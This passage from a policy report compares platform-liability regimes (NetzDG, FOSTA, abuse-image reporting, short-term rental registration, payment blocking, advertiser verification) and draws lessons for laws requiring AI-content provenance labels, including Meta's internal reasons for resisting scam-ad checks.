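In *Moderating Without Censuring*, written for a general audience, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán argued that NetzDG had reduced hate without harming public debate. The data support the claim about hate better than the claim about debate. Hateful language can decline because networks delete criminal posts, because they delete rude but lawful ones, or because people write more carefully. Nobody had lawyers check a random sample of the deleted posts, so it is still unknown whether NetzDG led networks to delete many lawful posts. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, accept that removals may distort online speech and recommend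 clear, narrow rules based on existing law.

German courts gradually made careless deletion legally riskier for platforms. Users sued Facebook to have posts restored, and in 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the company had to tell users about a removal, give the reason and let them respond. Parliament added a review procedure to NetzDG in the same year.

Germany repealed most of NetzDG in May 2024, when it passed the law that puts the DSA into effect there. The DSA has no fixed 24-hour limit, and it covers every kind of illegal content. It gives uploaders reasons for a platform's decision, a complaints procedure and access to independent dispute bodies. It also requires platforms to suspend the complaints of people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. A large platform that neglects these duties risks the same fine as one that ignores illegal posts.

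NetzDG is the most encouraging precedent for a duty that a regulator enforces against a whole service. But it is a poor guide to India's rules, which give hosts two or three hours to remove content that NetzDG would have given them days to consider.

### FOSTA and the market for sex advertising

The US Congress took a harsher approach in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). FOSTA made it a federal crime to run an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person" (Reason, 2021). It also removed Section 230's protection against civil suits over sex trafficking and against state prosecutions over trafficking or websites that promote prostitution. Prostitution, unlike trafficking, need not involve exploitation, so the law also covered advertising by people who had chosen sex work.

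Some services closed sections within days. On 23 March 2018, two days after Congress passed the bill, Craigslist shut its American personal advertisements, saying it could not take the legal risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts, and Pounced.org, a small dating site for furry fans, closed. Most people using Craigslist's personals were not advertising commercial sex, but the company could not easily tell which ones were.

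Other effects are much harder to attribute to FOSTA because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for commercial sex advertisements, on 6 April, five days before the president signed the law. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how people who controlled such platforms responded to the two events by moving them overseas. OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* notes that nobody can attribute the market's changes to one event or the other. Craigslist's closure of its personals section is an exception because it happened two weeks before the seizure.

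FOSTA produced few cases. By 2021 federal prosecutors had used its new criminal provision once, and no court had awarded civil damages under the relevant section. Prosecutors told the GAO that the criminal provision was new and that other laws already worked. According to FEDagent's *GAO Releases Report on Online Sex Trafficking and Enforcement Actions*, the Justice Department brought at least 11 cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled platforms in this market. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, GAO official Gretta Goodwin agreed that no wave of prosecutions had followed, but warned that it might be too early to judge a three-year-old law by this record.

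Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* reports that FOSTA probably put sex workers at greater risk. Many lost the websites where they advertised and communicated, and some had to work on the street in dangerous conditions. The law may also have made trafficking harder to investigate. These findings are plausible, but the research designs behind them are weaker than the German study's, because FOSTA applied to the whole country at once, Backpage disappeared at almost the same time, and there is no reliable count of sex workers to sample from.

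In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA but read it narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution. By then, some services had already chosen to close. A broad rule can change what hosts carry before anyone is prosecuted under it, and a later clarification may not reverse the change. If a law threatened hosts with prosecution for carrying deceptive deepfakes without clearly defining "deceptive", a large host could respond by banning all AI-made videos of politicians, including satire.

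### Known and new images of child abuse

American law requires hosts that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, but does not require them to search for it. Under the U.S. Code, a host that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for a later one if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and somewhat less if it is smaller. The U.S. Code (2022) capped these fines at $150,000 and $300,000.

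Under the same section, hosts need not monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material. Such provisions matter because of the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires the government to get a warrant before a search. A company that searches its own service by choice is a private party, but if the government forced it to search, a court might treat it as the government's agent and exclude the evidence. Park (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, considers whether the Cooper Davis Act, a proposed reporting duty for online drug sales, would turn hosts into government agents.

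Many large hosts search for abuse images anyway, and the clearing house received about 20.5 million reports in 2024. The hosts mostly use software that compares each upload with a shared list of hashes. Trained staff add an image's hash to the list after confirming that the image shows abuse, so the software does not have to judge what a picture shows. The hashes are perceptual, meaning that a resized or recompressed copy produces nearly the same value.

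A new image has no entry on the list, so software has to estimate the age of the person and whether the picture is sexual. That is much harder, and the rarity of the material adds to the difficulty. Suppose 10,000 of a billion uploads are new abuse images. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other uploads would find 9,000 and raise about a million false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

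Errors can have severe consequences. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had flagged a father's photographs of his toddler's infection, taken at a nurse's request for a doctor, as child sexual abuse material. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. There is no public comparison of error rates for known and new images on real services, so the argument that matching makes fewer errors rests mainly on how the two methods work.

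Hosts could use the same division of labour for AI content. Once someone has established that the fake video of the mayor is AI-made, other hosts could match copies of it against a shared list, even after the signed record is gone. Matching would not catch the first upload, and the list would need a way to remove mistakes, since Content ID has produced wrong claims.

### What a host can check and what a mistake costs it

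Much of the difference between these regimes comes from how easily a host can check whether a post breaks the rule and whether the host loses anything by acting against a lawful post.

| Regime | What the host must work out | Cost to the host of acting wrongly | Best-supported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512 | Whether the notice is complete; ownership and fair use are much harder | Almost none | Google removed 97.5% of the material reported; at least 4.2% of requests named the wrong material |
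| Content ID | Whether an upload matches a reference file | Almost none | Accurate matching, but wrong claims on 45% of the free classical recordings tested |
| NetzDG | Whether a post commits a listed crime | None at first; later, court orders to restore posts | Less hateful posts and fewer hate crimes; over-removal unmeasured |
| FOSTA | Whether a service promotes prostitution | Lost users | Craigslist closed a whole section; one federal prosecution by 2021 |
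| Abuse images | Whether an upload matches a confirmed image | Little | Millions of reports without a duty to search |

The costs in the third column come from users and courts as well as from statutes, and the size of the penalty also affects how hosts respond. NetzDG required hosts to make difficult judgements, but it gave them time to decide and fined only systemic failure, and hosts rejected most complaints. FOSTA required a difficult judgement under threat of prison, and some hosts stopped offering the service.

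A duty to read existing AI marks resembles a duty to match uploads against a list, because software can do both without judging the content. A duty to find unmarked AI content resembles a duty to search for new abuse images, except that AI content is much more common and a false alarm does less harm. Under either duty, a host that wrongly labels genuine footage as AI usually pays nothing, and neither California's law for hosts nor India's rules fine it for the mistake. To change that, legislators could give uploaders a free appeal that has a short deadline and does not reveal their address to a complainant, and let the regulator fine hosts whose labels are often wrong.

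## Platform liability for home rentals, payments and advertising

Software can check a credential, such as a licence number, as easily as it can match an upload against a list. Several laws require intermediaries to run such checks and refuse business from anyone who fails. Reading a provenance record is a similar check, so experience with these laws helps predict what a duty on hosting platforms could achieve for AI content.

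### Registration in San Francisco and Chicago

Many cities limit short-term rentals to protect their housing stock. San Francisco required hosts to register, but some did not. Airbnb and its rival HomeAway sued the city, failed to have the rules suspended, and settled in May 2017. *Airbnb Sheds Thousands of Hosts in San Francisco* (Brasuell, 2018) reported that the settlement required the sites to remove unregistered hosts by 16 January 2018. After that, arranging a booking for an unregistered home could cost them up to $1,000 a day per listing.

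Airbnb's listings in San Francisco fell from roughly 8,900 in August 2017 to just over 4,000 by the registration deadline, according to CBS News' *6,000 Short-Term Rentals Disappear From San Francisco Almost Overnight*. Listings on FlipKey, a smaller site, fell from 555 to about 57. Airbnb expected many landlords to register late and return, so these figures may overstate the lasting effect.

*Is Sharing Really Caring?* (Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay, 2021) measured the effect of enforcement by comparing neighbourhoods in San Francisco and Chicago with others in the same metropolitan areas but outside the city limits. Enforcement cut a listing's chance of being available in a given month by 40% and the number of nights booked by 37%, and both reductions lasted.

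In both cities, Airbnb began removing unregistered listings about four months after the registration rules took effect. The timing of the fall fits earlier research in which rules worked much less well without Airbnb's help. This supports the argument for placing duties on platforms, since the rules for landlords worked best once Airbnb enforced them. Enforcement also led foreclosures to more than double, from a low base, in the neighbourhoods with the most Airbnb listings, probably because some owners had relied on the income.

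### Why Section 230 did not protect the booking sites

Santa Monica's 2015 ordinance banned rentals of 30 days or less unless a licensed resident stayed in the home with the guests. It also barred platforms from advertising or facilitating unauthorised rentals. After Airbnb and HomeAway sued, the city rewrote the platforms' duties in 2017 to focus on transactions. Platforms had to collect taxes, give the city booking data, and refuse to complete a booking for any home not on the city's registry. A platform that met these duties was presumed to comply with the law.

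The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld this version of the ordinance in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019). The platforms argued that the ordinance treated them as publishers, contrary to Section 230, because they would have to monitor listings and compare them with the registry. The court answered that they had to check only booking requests, which were "distinct, internal, and nonpublic". An unlicensed home could stay on the site as long as nobody could book it.

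The companies replied that no sensible business would keep a site full of homes that nobody could book. The court accepted that the companies would remove the listings, but considered this their own choice. Its test was whether the duty would necessarily require a company to monitor other people's content.

The First Amendment claim failed because completing a booking is not a form of expression. The court noted that the ordinance did not cover Craigslist, which advertised the same homes but did not process bookings. Goldman (2019), in *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling*, found the outcome unsurprising after a similar 2016 ruling in a San Francisco case, but criticised the opinion's "overexpansive language".

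The decision offers only limited support for AB 853, California's law on showing provenance data. When someone uploads the clip of the mayor, there is no separate transaction to regulate. The video site has to examine the file and change what viewers see beside it, which is much closer to publishing.

A rule about payments would fit the decision better. For example, a state could forbid video sites from sharing advertising revenue with accounts that had not declared their use of AI. The site could leave an undeclared video up and pay nothing for it. But payment for a video is closer to expression than payment for a room. Opponents would cite a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that diverted criminals' income from books about their crimes.

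### New York checks every booking

The New York City Council's *Local Law 18* (2022) describes a more thorough check, which the city began enforcing in September 2023:

1. A permanent resident applies for a registration number. The city verifies the building's legal status, looks for dangerous code violations and confirms that the owner has not prohibited short-term rentals.
2. Before taking a fee, the platform sends the city's system the number, the listing's identifier, and the landlord's name and address.
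3. If the number is valid and everything matches, the system returns a confirmation code.
4. Each month, the platform reports the codes for its transactions.

The city has already judged whether a rental is lawful, so the platform never has to. A platform can owe up to $1,500 for each fee it takes without checking the rental, or up to three times the fee if it can show how much it charged.

Estimates of the law's effect all show that most of New York's Airbnb listings disappeared, but the figures vary, probably because people define a listing differently. Marketplace's *As New York cracks down on rentals, Airbnb hosts go underground* (2023) reported more than 22,000 listings in August 2023 and just above 3,000 two months later. WNYC's *These Bed-Stuy blocks lost 80% of their Airbnbs* (2024) reported an 85% fall over a year, from more than 12,000 to fewer than 2,000. Airbnb, which opposes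 the law, puts the fall at about 92% in *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs*.

Many of the homes moved to another part of the market. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, published in the newsletter datastream, traced the banned listings to January 2024. By then 44% had left Airbnb, 42% required stays of at least 30 nights, 7% offered only a private room, and 7% were still short-term rentals. Airbnb activity in Jersey City and Newark, across the river, has since risen by 241%. Some landlords turned to Craigslist and Facebook, according to Skift (2023). The law applies to sites that take a fee for bookings, so advertisements on other sites are not checked.

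The law's benefit to tenants is less certain than its effect on listings. The same newsletter compared rents in neighbourhoods with many and few Airbnbs, and estimated that the ban saved a typical tenant $52 a year, with a margin of error from a $71 loss to a $175 saving. A labelling duty could similarly get platforms to show every mark they receive without much changing what viewers believe. The city has kept the rules, and in December 2026 it rejected another request from Airbnb to ease them (Chu, 2026, *Mamdani’s admin shuts down Airbnb CEO’s comeback push*).

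### Valid numbers on illegal rentals

A landlord can register honestly and later break the rules. In June 2025, the New York City Office of Special Enforcement estimated in *New York City Steps Up Enforcement of Illegal Short-Term Rental Activity* that about 20% of registered listings had reverted to illegal use, such as offering an entire home or accepting more than two guests. A later partial review found 27%, according to Skift's *NYC Finds 27% of Approved Short-Term Rental Listings Are Now Illegal*.

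The city told Skift that Airbnb was complying with the law because it verified registrations, but did not block listings that landlords later made illegal. A platform must verify a registration again when it knows, or should know, that the verified data have changed. Those data include the landlord's name and the address, but not the number of guests.

In the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New York City Sues Landlord*, the city accuses other landlords of using fraudulent documents to obtain six registrations, which it says led to about 1,400 illegal rentals and more than $1.3 million in payouts. The city has been slow to revoke registrations. It had more than 3,500 registered landlords by September 2026 and had revoked 17 registrations in the year to June, all for false statements, according to the office's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*.

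Provenance data would solve the first of these problems better than a registration number does, because altering a clip invalidates its signed record, but it would be no better against people who lie from the start.

When a law relies on landlords to display a registration number and platforms do not check it first, many listings can break the rules, as happened in Spain. The country's consumer ministry had Airbnb remove nearly 65,000 listings, and then found another 54,728 without the number, which has been required since July 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Consumer Affairs). Some of the removed listings had false numbers. The ministry fined Airbnb €64 million, and a Madrid court refused to suspend the fine, according to Ara's *The court orders Airbnb to pay a $64 million fine*.

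An EU regulation has been in force since May 2026 in countries that choose to apply it. According to EUR-Lex's summary, it requires platforms to ask landlords to declare whether registration applies to them, check declarations and registration numbers at random, and report invalid ones. Platforms could similarly have trained staff check a random sample of uploaders' declarations about AI, instead of verifying every declaration as India requires of large platforms. This would let them estimate how often uploaders give false answers, while mislabelling far fewer genuine videos than a classifier would.

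### Payment codes and refunds for fraud

The United States has used payment firms against online casinos, many of which operate abroad, beyond the reach of American prosecutors. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 and its implementing rule, Regulation GG, require payment firms to have policies reasonably designed to identify and block illegal gambling payments. Card networks can use one code for the merchant's type of business and another to show that the customer paid online, so a bank can decline payments that carry both the gambling and online codes. A firm that blocks a lawful payment is not liable if it reasonably believed the payment was illegal.

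The card networks' gambling code showed that a merchant took bets, but not whether it had a licence. When New Jersey legalised online casinos in 2013, banks declined many payments to licensed casinos, and the card networks later created a separate code for them. A mark showing that a clip is AI-generated has the same weakness as the first code, because it does not show whether the clip is unlawful.

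Merchants also had a reason to use the wrong code. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three large poker sites, including PokerStars, with disguising players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls.

Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on the EU's new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. According to Linklaters, a platform will be liable to a payment firm that has reimbursed a defrauded customer if the platform knew about the fraudulent content from a report and failed to remove it. Suppose a video site leaves up a fake video of a mayor recommending an investment after someone reports it. If a viewer then loses €5,000 to the scam and the bank refunds the money, the bank can claim it back from the site, and nobody has to prove that the video was AI-made.

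This differs from ordinary notice and takedown because the claimant is a bank, which handles many such cases and can afford lawyers. It gives platforms a stronger reason to act on good reports, but also a reason to act on bad ones, as copyright liability does.

The agreed text also allows large platforms and search engines to carry advertisements for financial services only if the advertiser is authorised in the member state concerned, Finextra reports. Parliament's economic affairs committee voted on the text on 5 May 2026, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). The text still needed formal adoption by the full Parliament and the Council, so the rules were not yet binding on platforms.

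### Identity checks for advertisers

Under universal advertiser verification, a platform checks every advertiser's identity before it accepts an advertisement. Regulators often also want platforms to show users some of this information, such as the advertiser's location. Google announced in 2020 that it would introduce verification gradually, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, according to Carrier Management (2025). Verification is therefore feasible on a very large scale.

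Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act requires advertising platforms to disclose who is behind an advertisement. In July, TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025) reported that the digital ministry had fined Meta NT$15 million, about $512,000, over 23 cases of incomplete information. A further fine of NT$2.5 million followed in August for 1,763 infractions, of which 1,686 concerned missing advertiser information and 77 concerned fake advertisements that Meta had not removed within 24 hours, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Missing information was probably easier to prove, because an official can see that a name is absent without deciding whether an advertisement is a scam.

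The evidence that scams fell as a result is poor. mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* attributes a 7% fall in losses from fake investments to Meta's work with the authorities, but another version of the same headline gives 7.8 million ads and 70%. The second pair is more likely, because Chinese writes 7.8 million as 780 units of ten thousand and often expresses 70% as seven tenths, both of which are easy to mistranslate. Even a 70% fall would not show how much verification helped, because Taiwan also had a 24-hour removal deadline and other anti-fraud measures.

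Scammers blocked by identity checks in one country can still target another. A reporter wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that when he created a test scam, Meta's system would not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, which require verification, but let him choose the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil. One test cannot show how many scammers get around the checks this way. Meta applies the check country by country, and could close this gap by verifying every advertiser everywhere.

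Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* reports that Meta, whose internal documents estimate what stricter rules would cost it, argues that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best with other tools. Meta has an obvious interest in arguing this, but the point is correct. Verification identifies the person who paid, who may be using a stolen identity or a hired front. It also does nothing about scams that begin with a friend request or a private message. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, wants platforms to provide real-time alerts for those scams.

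### How a provenance record differs from a registration number

| Credential | Who issues it | What its absence means | What the platform does without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York rental number | The city, after checking the home | The short-term rental is illegal, apart from exempt buildings such as hotels | Takes no fee for a booking |
| Authorisation for financial services, in the agreed EU text | A financial regulator | The firm may not offer the service in that country | Refuses the advertisement |
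| Advertiser's verified identity | The platform, after checking documents | The advertiser has not shown who it is | Refuses the advertisement |
| Provenance record on a clip | The maker of the AI tool, camera or editing software | Very little | Shows the clip without a notice |

People want to show the first three credentials because they cannot do business without them. A New York landlord who deletes the registration number from a listing, for example, loses the booking. A mark of AI origin is closer to an admission than a permit, so the people the rule most needs to reach have a reason to remove it. If a hoaxer deletes the record from a fake video of the mayor, the video can reach viewers who do not know it is fake.

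A signature on a genuine recording is more like a permit, since honest people benefit from displaying it. But a missing signature means little unless almost everyone uses one. Suppose, for illustration, that 200,000 of a million uploads are AI-made and 140,000 of those still carry a mark. Of the 800,000 genuine uploads, 1% have a camera's signature. That leaves 852,000 uploads with neither a mark nor a signature. Only 60,000 of these, or 7%, are AI-made, so a platform that treated them all as suspicious would be wrong about 93% of them.

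If 95% of the genuine uploads were signed, only 40,000 of them would lack a record, and 60% of the uploads without a record would be AI-made. Raising that share to 95% would require cameras and editing software to sign about 99.6% of genuine uploads, and every platform to preserve the signatures. California's rule for camera makers covers only new devices, so such coverage is many years away.

Someone would also have to decide who may sign and what happens when a signer is dishonest. New York can revoke a host's registration number and notify the booking sites. A private industry body maintains C2PA's list of trusted signers, however, and a person whose genuine recording fails the check has no public authority to appeal to.

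Even if almost all content carried a signed record of its origin, platforms should not refuse unsigned content the way Airbnb refuses unregistered apartments. A resident without a registration number loses some income, but a witness who films a police beating on an old phone, or who removes the record to hide their identity, would lose the chance to publish evidence. American courts would probably treat a law requiring a credential before publication as a prior restraint, a form of censorship they almost never allow. Labeling the clip's origin as unknown would do much less harm.

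The comparison already works fairly well for paid advertising. The platform knows its customers, takes their money and can refuse an advertisement before anyone sees it. A law could require every advertiser to verify its identity and declare any realistic AI-made images, voices or video. An advertisement without a declaration would not be ready to run, whereas a platform usually can't conclude anything from a missing record on an ordinary user's video. An advertiser could still make a false declaration, but the platform would know whom to pursue.

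## Why large platforms resist

Google began verifying all its advertisers without waiting for a general legal duty, but Meta did not. The evidence of Meta's reasons is unusually good because Reuters obtained internal documents from its finance, legal, policy and safety teams and reported on them in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the reports from November and mid-December, and Carrier Management carried another from 31 December. These reports concern scam advertisements at Meta, so motives for resisting AI labels, and motives at other platforms, must mostly be inferred from what the companies do.

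### Revenue from advertisements that break the rules

In late 2024 Meta staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion that year, or 10% of revenue. About $7 billion a year came from scam ads with clear signs of fraud, which Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion times a day. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure.

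Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more in its advertising auction, so it sold fewer scam advertisements but earned more from each. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that in tests this "penalty bid" reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total advertising revenue. Meta was also more lenient with large advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

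A high threshold protects honest advertisers from wrongful bans, but it also shows that the worry that platforms remove too much applies poorly to paid content. In the earlier model, a platform deletes doubtful posts too readily because it earns about a cent from each. It can earn far more from an advertisement, so it has a reason to keep a doubtful one.

According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take measures costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

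The clearest evidence comes from China, whose companies can advertise on Meta's platforms abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut prohibited advertisements from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. Meta then told the team to pause, after what a document called "follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

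Some of the scam advertisements used AI-made celebrity endorsements, but Reuters reported no estimate of how many, so this evidence doesn't show what an AI labelling duty would cost Meta.

### The cost of checking

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, or 1.2% of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Blocking advertisers who did not verify could also lose it up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion, about four times the cost of the checks. Staff thought they could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks, so the main obstacle was not technical.

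No large platform has published a comparable figure for AI labels. The Consumer Technology Association described the burdens of AB 853, California's provenance law, as "ranging from extremely costly to technologically infeasible", but gave no amounts. Reading signed records should be much cheaper than verifying advertisers, since free software exists and platforms do not have to collect anyone's documents. Classifiers cost more, because engineers must retrain them as generators change and staff must handle disputes.

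By 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It also told safety staff to limit their use of computing resources while it spent heavily on virtual reality and AI. Stone said the company had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam advertising.

### Lower engagement with labelled posts

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied TikTok after it began requiring AI disclosures, and ran eight preregistered experiments. According to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, disclosed posts received 7% to 8% fewer likes in a TikTok sample of more than 1.1 million posts. Viewers felt less connected to creators they thought had made less effort. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require skill.

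Sørensen's Danish study, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, found larger effects in two online experiments in which almost 700 people saw posts with different labels. The label "AI-generated" reduced emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts and 27 points for informative ones. People in an experiment are asked to pay attention to a post, so the TikTok figure is probably a better guide to ordinary scrolling. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in their much smaller TikTok sample.

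Unlabelled AI content can do well. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compared LinkedIn posts by the same authors and found that those written or edited with AI drew more comments and reactions. Authors may use AI for the posts they care about most, so AI may not be the cause of the higher engagement.

Platforms lose less than uploaders do, because a viewer who skips one post usually moves on to another. If a tenth of the posts people see carried an AI label and each lost 7% of its interactions, total interactions would fall by at most 0.7%. But if revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose about $1.2 billion a year, which is a lot for a company that worried about losing 0.15% of its revenue.

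Michael Wessel, who worked on the Danish study, believes that many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook. The audits found that many labels are hard to see, but no published document shows that a company hid them to protect engagement.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform's choice of whether to make creators disclose AI use. The platform takes a share of each creator's revenue, and each creator decides whether to use AI and whether to admit it. Viewers value a post less if it has an AI label, and less still if the platform catches the creator hiding AI use. In this model, compulsory disclosure benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheaper to make than human-made content. If AI content is poor, disclosure mostly discourages creators from using AI. If it is very good, the label drives viewers away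 from posts they would have enjoyed.

In the model, the platform's most profitable policy moves from strict enforcement to partial checks, and eventually to none, as AI improves. Creators as a group lose from disclosure even when the platform gains. The model assumes that viewers keep discounting labelled content, which may change as AI becomes ordinary. If they do, voluntary labelling will weaken as convincing fakes become easier to make, which is a good argument for a legal duty.

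### The platforms' own AI tools

Google, Meta and TikTok offer AI tools that make the content a labelling duty would cover. When the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz created test advertisements promising a 10% weekly return, Meta's system offered to improve them with AI. Meta also planned capital spending of up to $72 billion in 2025, much of it for AI, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the existing business could pay for it.

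A company would presumably rather not put an unpopular label on its own product's output. OpenAI, which held back a text detector, had survey evidence that some users would leave. No comparable document has emerged from a large social network.

The companies' enthusiasm for AI content has limits too. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had withdrawn an Instagram photo tool after a week, and that Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube were turning against low-quality AI posts that their own tools had helped create. A feed that people find tiresome is also bad for advertising.

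### Lawsuits and the next exception

Meta gave scams the highest possible score in its 2025 ranking of legal, regulatory, financial and reputational risks. One analysis estimated that European and British rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion, more than the $7.9 billion it might lose by blocking unverified advertisers.

A company's knowledge can also be used against it in court. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters reports and accusing it of "knowingly and intentionally" exposing users to fraud. Rhode Island alleged in an October 2026 suit that Meta also helped create scam advertisements (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). That allegation matters because Section 230 protects a platform from liability only for information that someone else provided.

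Lawyers might therefore advise a platform not to measure a problem it does not intend to fix. The same concern is a weaker reason to resist AI labels, because the EU's safe harbour depends on whether a platform knows that content is illegal, and knowing that a clip is AI-made is not the same as knowing that it is unlawful. A platform that labels the fake clip of the mayor and then ignores a complaint about it is in more trouble, but mainly because of the complaint.

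Platforms may also fear that one exception to their immunity will lead to others. In the United States, FOSTA narrowed Section 230 in 2018, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act added a removal duty in 2025. No published document records a company opposing an AI labelling duty for this reason, but Meta's internal documents show a similar worry about advertiser verification. Staff noted that scammers blocked in one country moved to others, and a briefing prepared for Zuckerberg warned that regulators in those countries would probably crack down too.

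Taiwan gave large platforms reason to worry that a narrow duty will grow. Its 2023 law required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, and a year later regulators demanded verification of all advertisers. But the regulators acted after Meta had asked for more time and then failed to satisfy them, so the duty grew partly because Meta complied badly.

### What the penalties add up to

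If a court counted one violation a day, California's penalty would total $1.825 million a year. Meta took in about that much revenue every six minutes in 2024.

The penalty clause, which AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) reproduces, could also allow violations to be counted by clip. The duty to provide an interface applies to the whole site, so it makes sense to count its violations by day. The ban on knowingly stripping provenance data protects the data in particular content, so a prosecutor could argue that each stripped file is a violation. A court could also count violations of each of the four duties separately.

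| Penalty for one year | Amount | Share of Meta's 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation a day | $1.825 million | 0.001% |
| California, four duties breached every day | $7.3 million | 0.004% |
| California, one violation for each of a million clips | $5 billion | 3% |
| DSA, maximum fine | $9.9 billion | 6% |

If California's penalty is counted per day, the DSA maximum is about 5,400 times as large. If each clip counts as a separate violation, it would take about 2 million clips for California's penalty to match the DSA maximum. California's penalty may still be enough to enforce a duty that costs little to meet, especially since few companies want the attorney general to sue them, but it would be a minor business expense when a duty threatens revenue.

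Meta made this kind of comparison itself. It expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the ones with "higher legal risk". According to a November 2024 document, that revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement, and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulatory action was impending. Stone denied that this was company policy. The maximum DSA fine equals only about 17 months of revenue from those advertisements, although the Commission can add daily penalties if a company defies its decision.

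Markovic (2026) reported in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta did too little to limit scam advertisements. In the United States, a judge in Santa Fe fined Meta $25 billion in October 2026 over privacy and content moderation, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026). That is about 15% of Meta's 2024 revenue and more than twice the maximum fine under the DSA.

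Taiwan offers the best evidence that how regulators count violations matters. Its regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's figures imply annual sales there of about $1.9 billion, and about 10,600 such fines would have equalled that. Meta's staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and the company rushed to comply. It paid only about $590,000 in fines in 2025.

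### Rules that small rivals cannot afford

A strict duty can also help a large company. If detection software and staff cost $10 million a year whatever the size of the service, a platform with 2.5 million users would pay $4 per user, and one with 2 billion would pay half a cent. The large platform might accept the expense if it kept new competitors out.

This argument is strongest against requiring proactive detection, which needs training data and constant maintenance. It is weak against requiring platforms to read existing marks, because free software and California's user threshold limit the burden. However, a service that grows past the threshold takes on all the duties at once.

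The industry's conduct does not fit the theory well either. Trade associations whose members include the largest platforms opposed AB 853, which would be odd if those platforms expected the bill mainly to hurt their rivals. Such rules probably do give large firms some protection from competition, but the firms probably value it less than their freedom to choose what they check.

### Duties that large platforms accept

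Platforms have a commercial reason to do some of this work voluntarily. Rob Leathern, who ran Facebook's verification of political advertisers, told Fortune (2025) that advertising becomes less effective for everyone when people stop trusting it. All four platforms in the *Drowning in AI Slop* audit now apply AI labels automatically. YouTube has made its labels more prominent, and TikTok is testing controls over how much AI content users see. TikTok also reported removing 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tubefilter.

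Meta has accepted narrow legal duties that have a clear test. Since 2025 it has required anyone advertising securities in India to provide their registration with the country's financial regulator or, if exempt, to verify their identity or business another way (Barua, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*). The regulator has already decided who may sell investments, and the rule does not affect most of Meta's advertisers.

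Large platforms also prefer to set the terms of the rules themselves. In November 2024 Meta's staff proposed announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers, partly so that the company could "set our own definitions of verification" and negotiate better with lawmakers. Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Its internal "playbook" instead advised offering regulators a voluntary scheme, asking for time to let it work, and extending verification to "new and risky" advertisers after six months.

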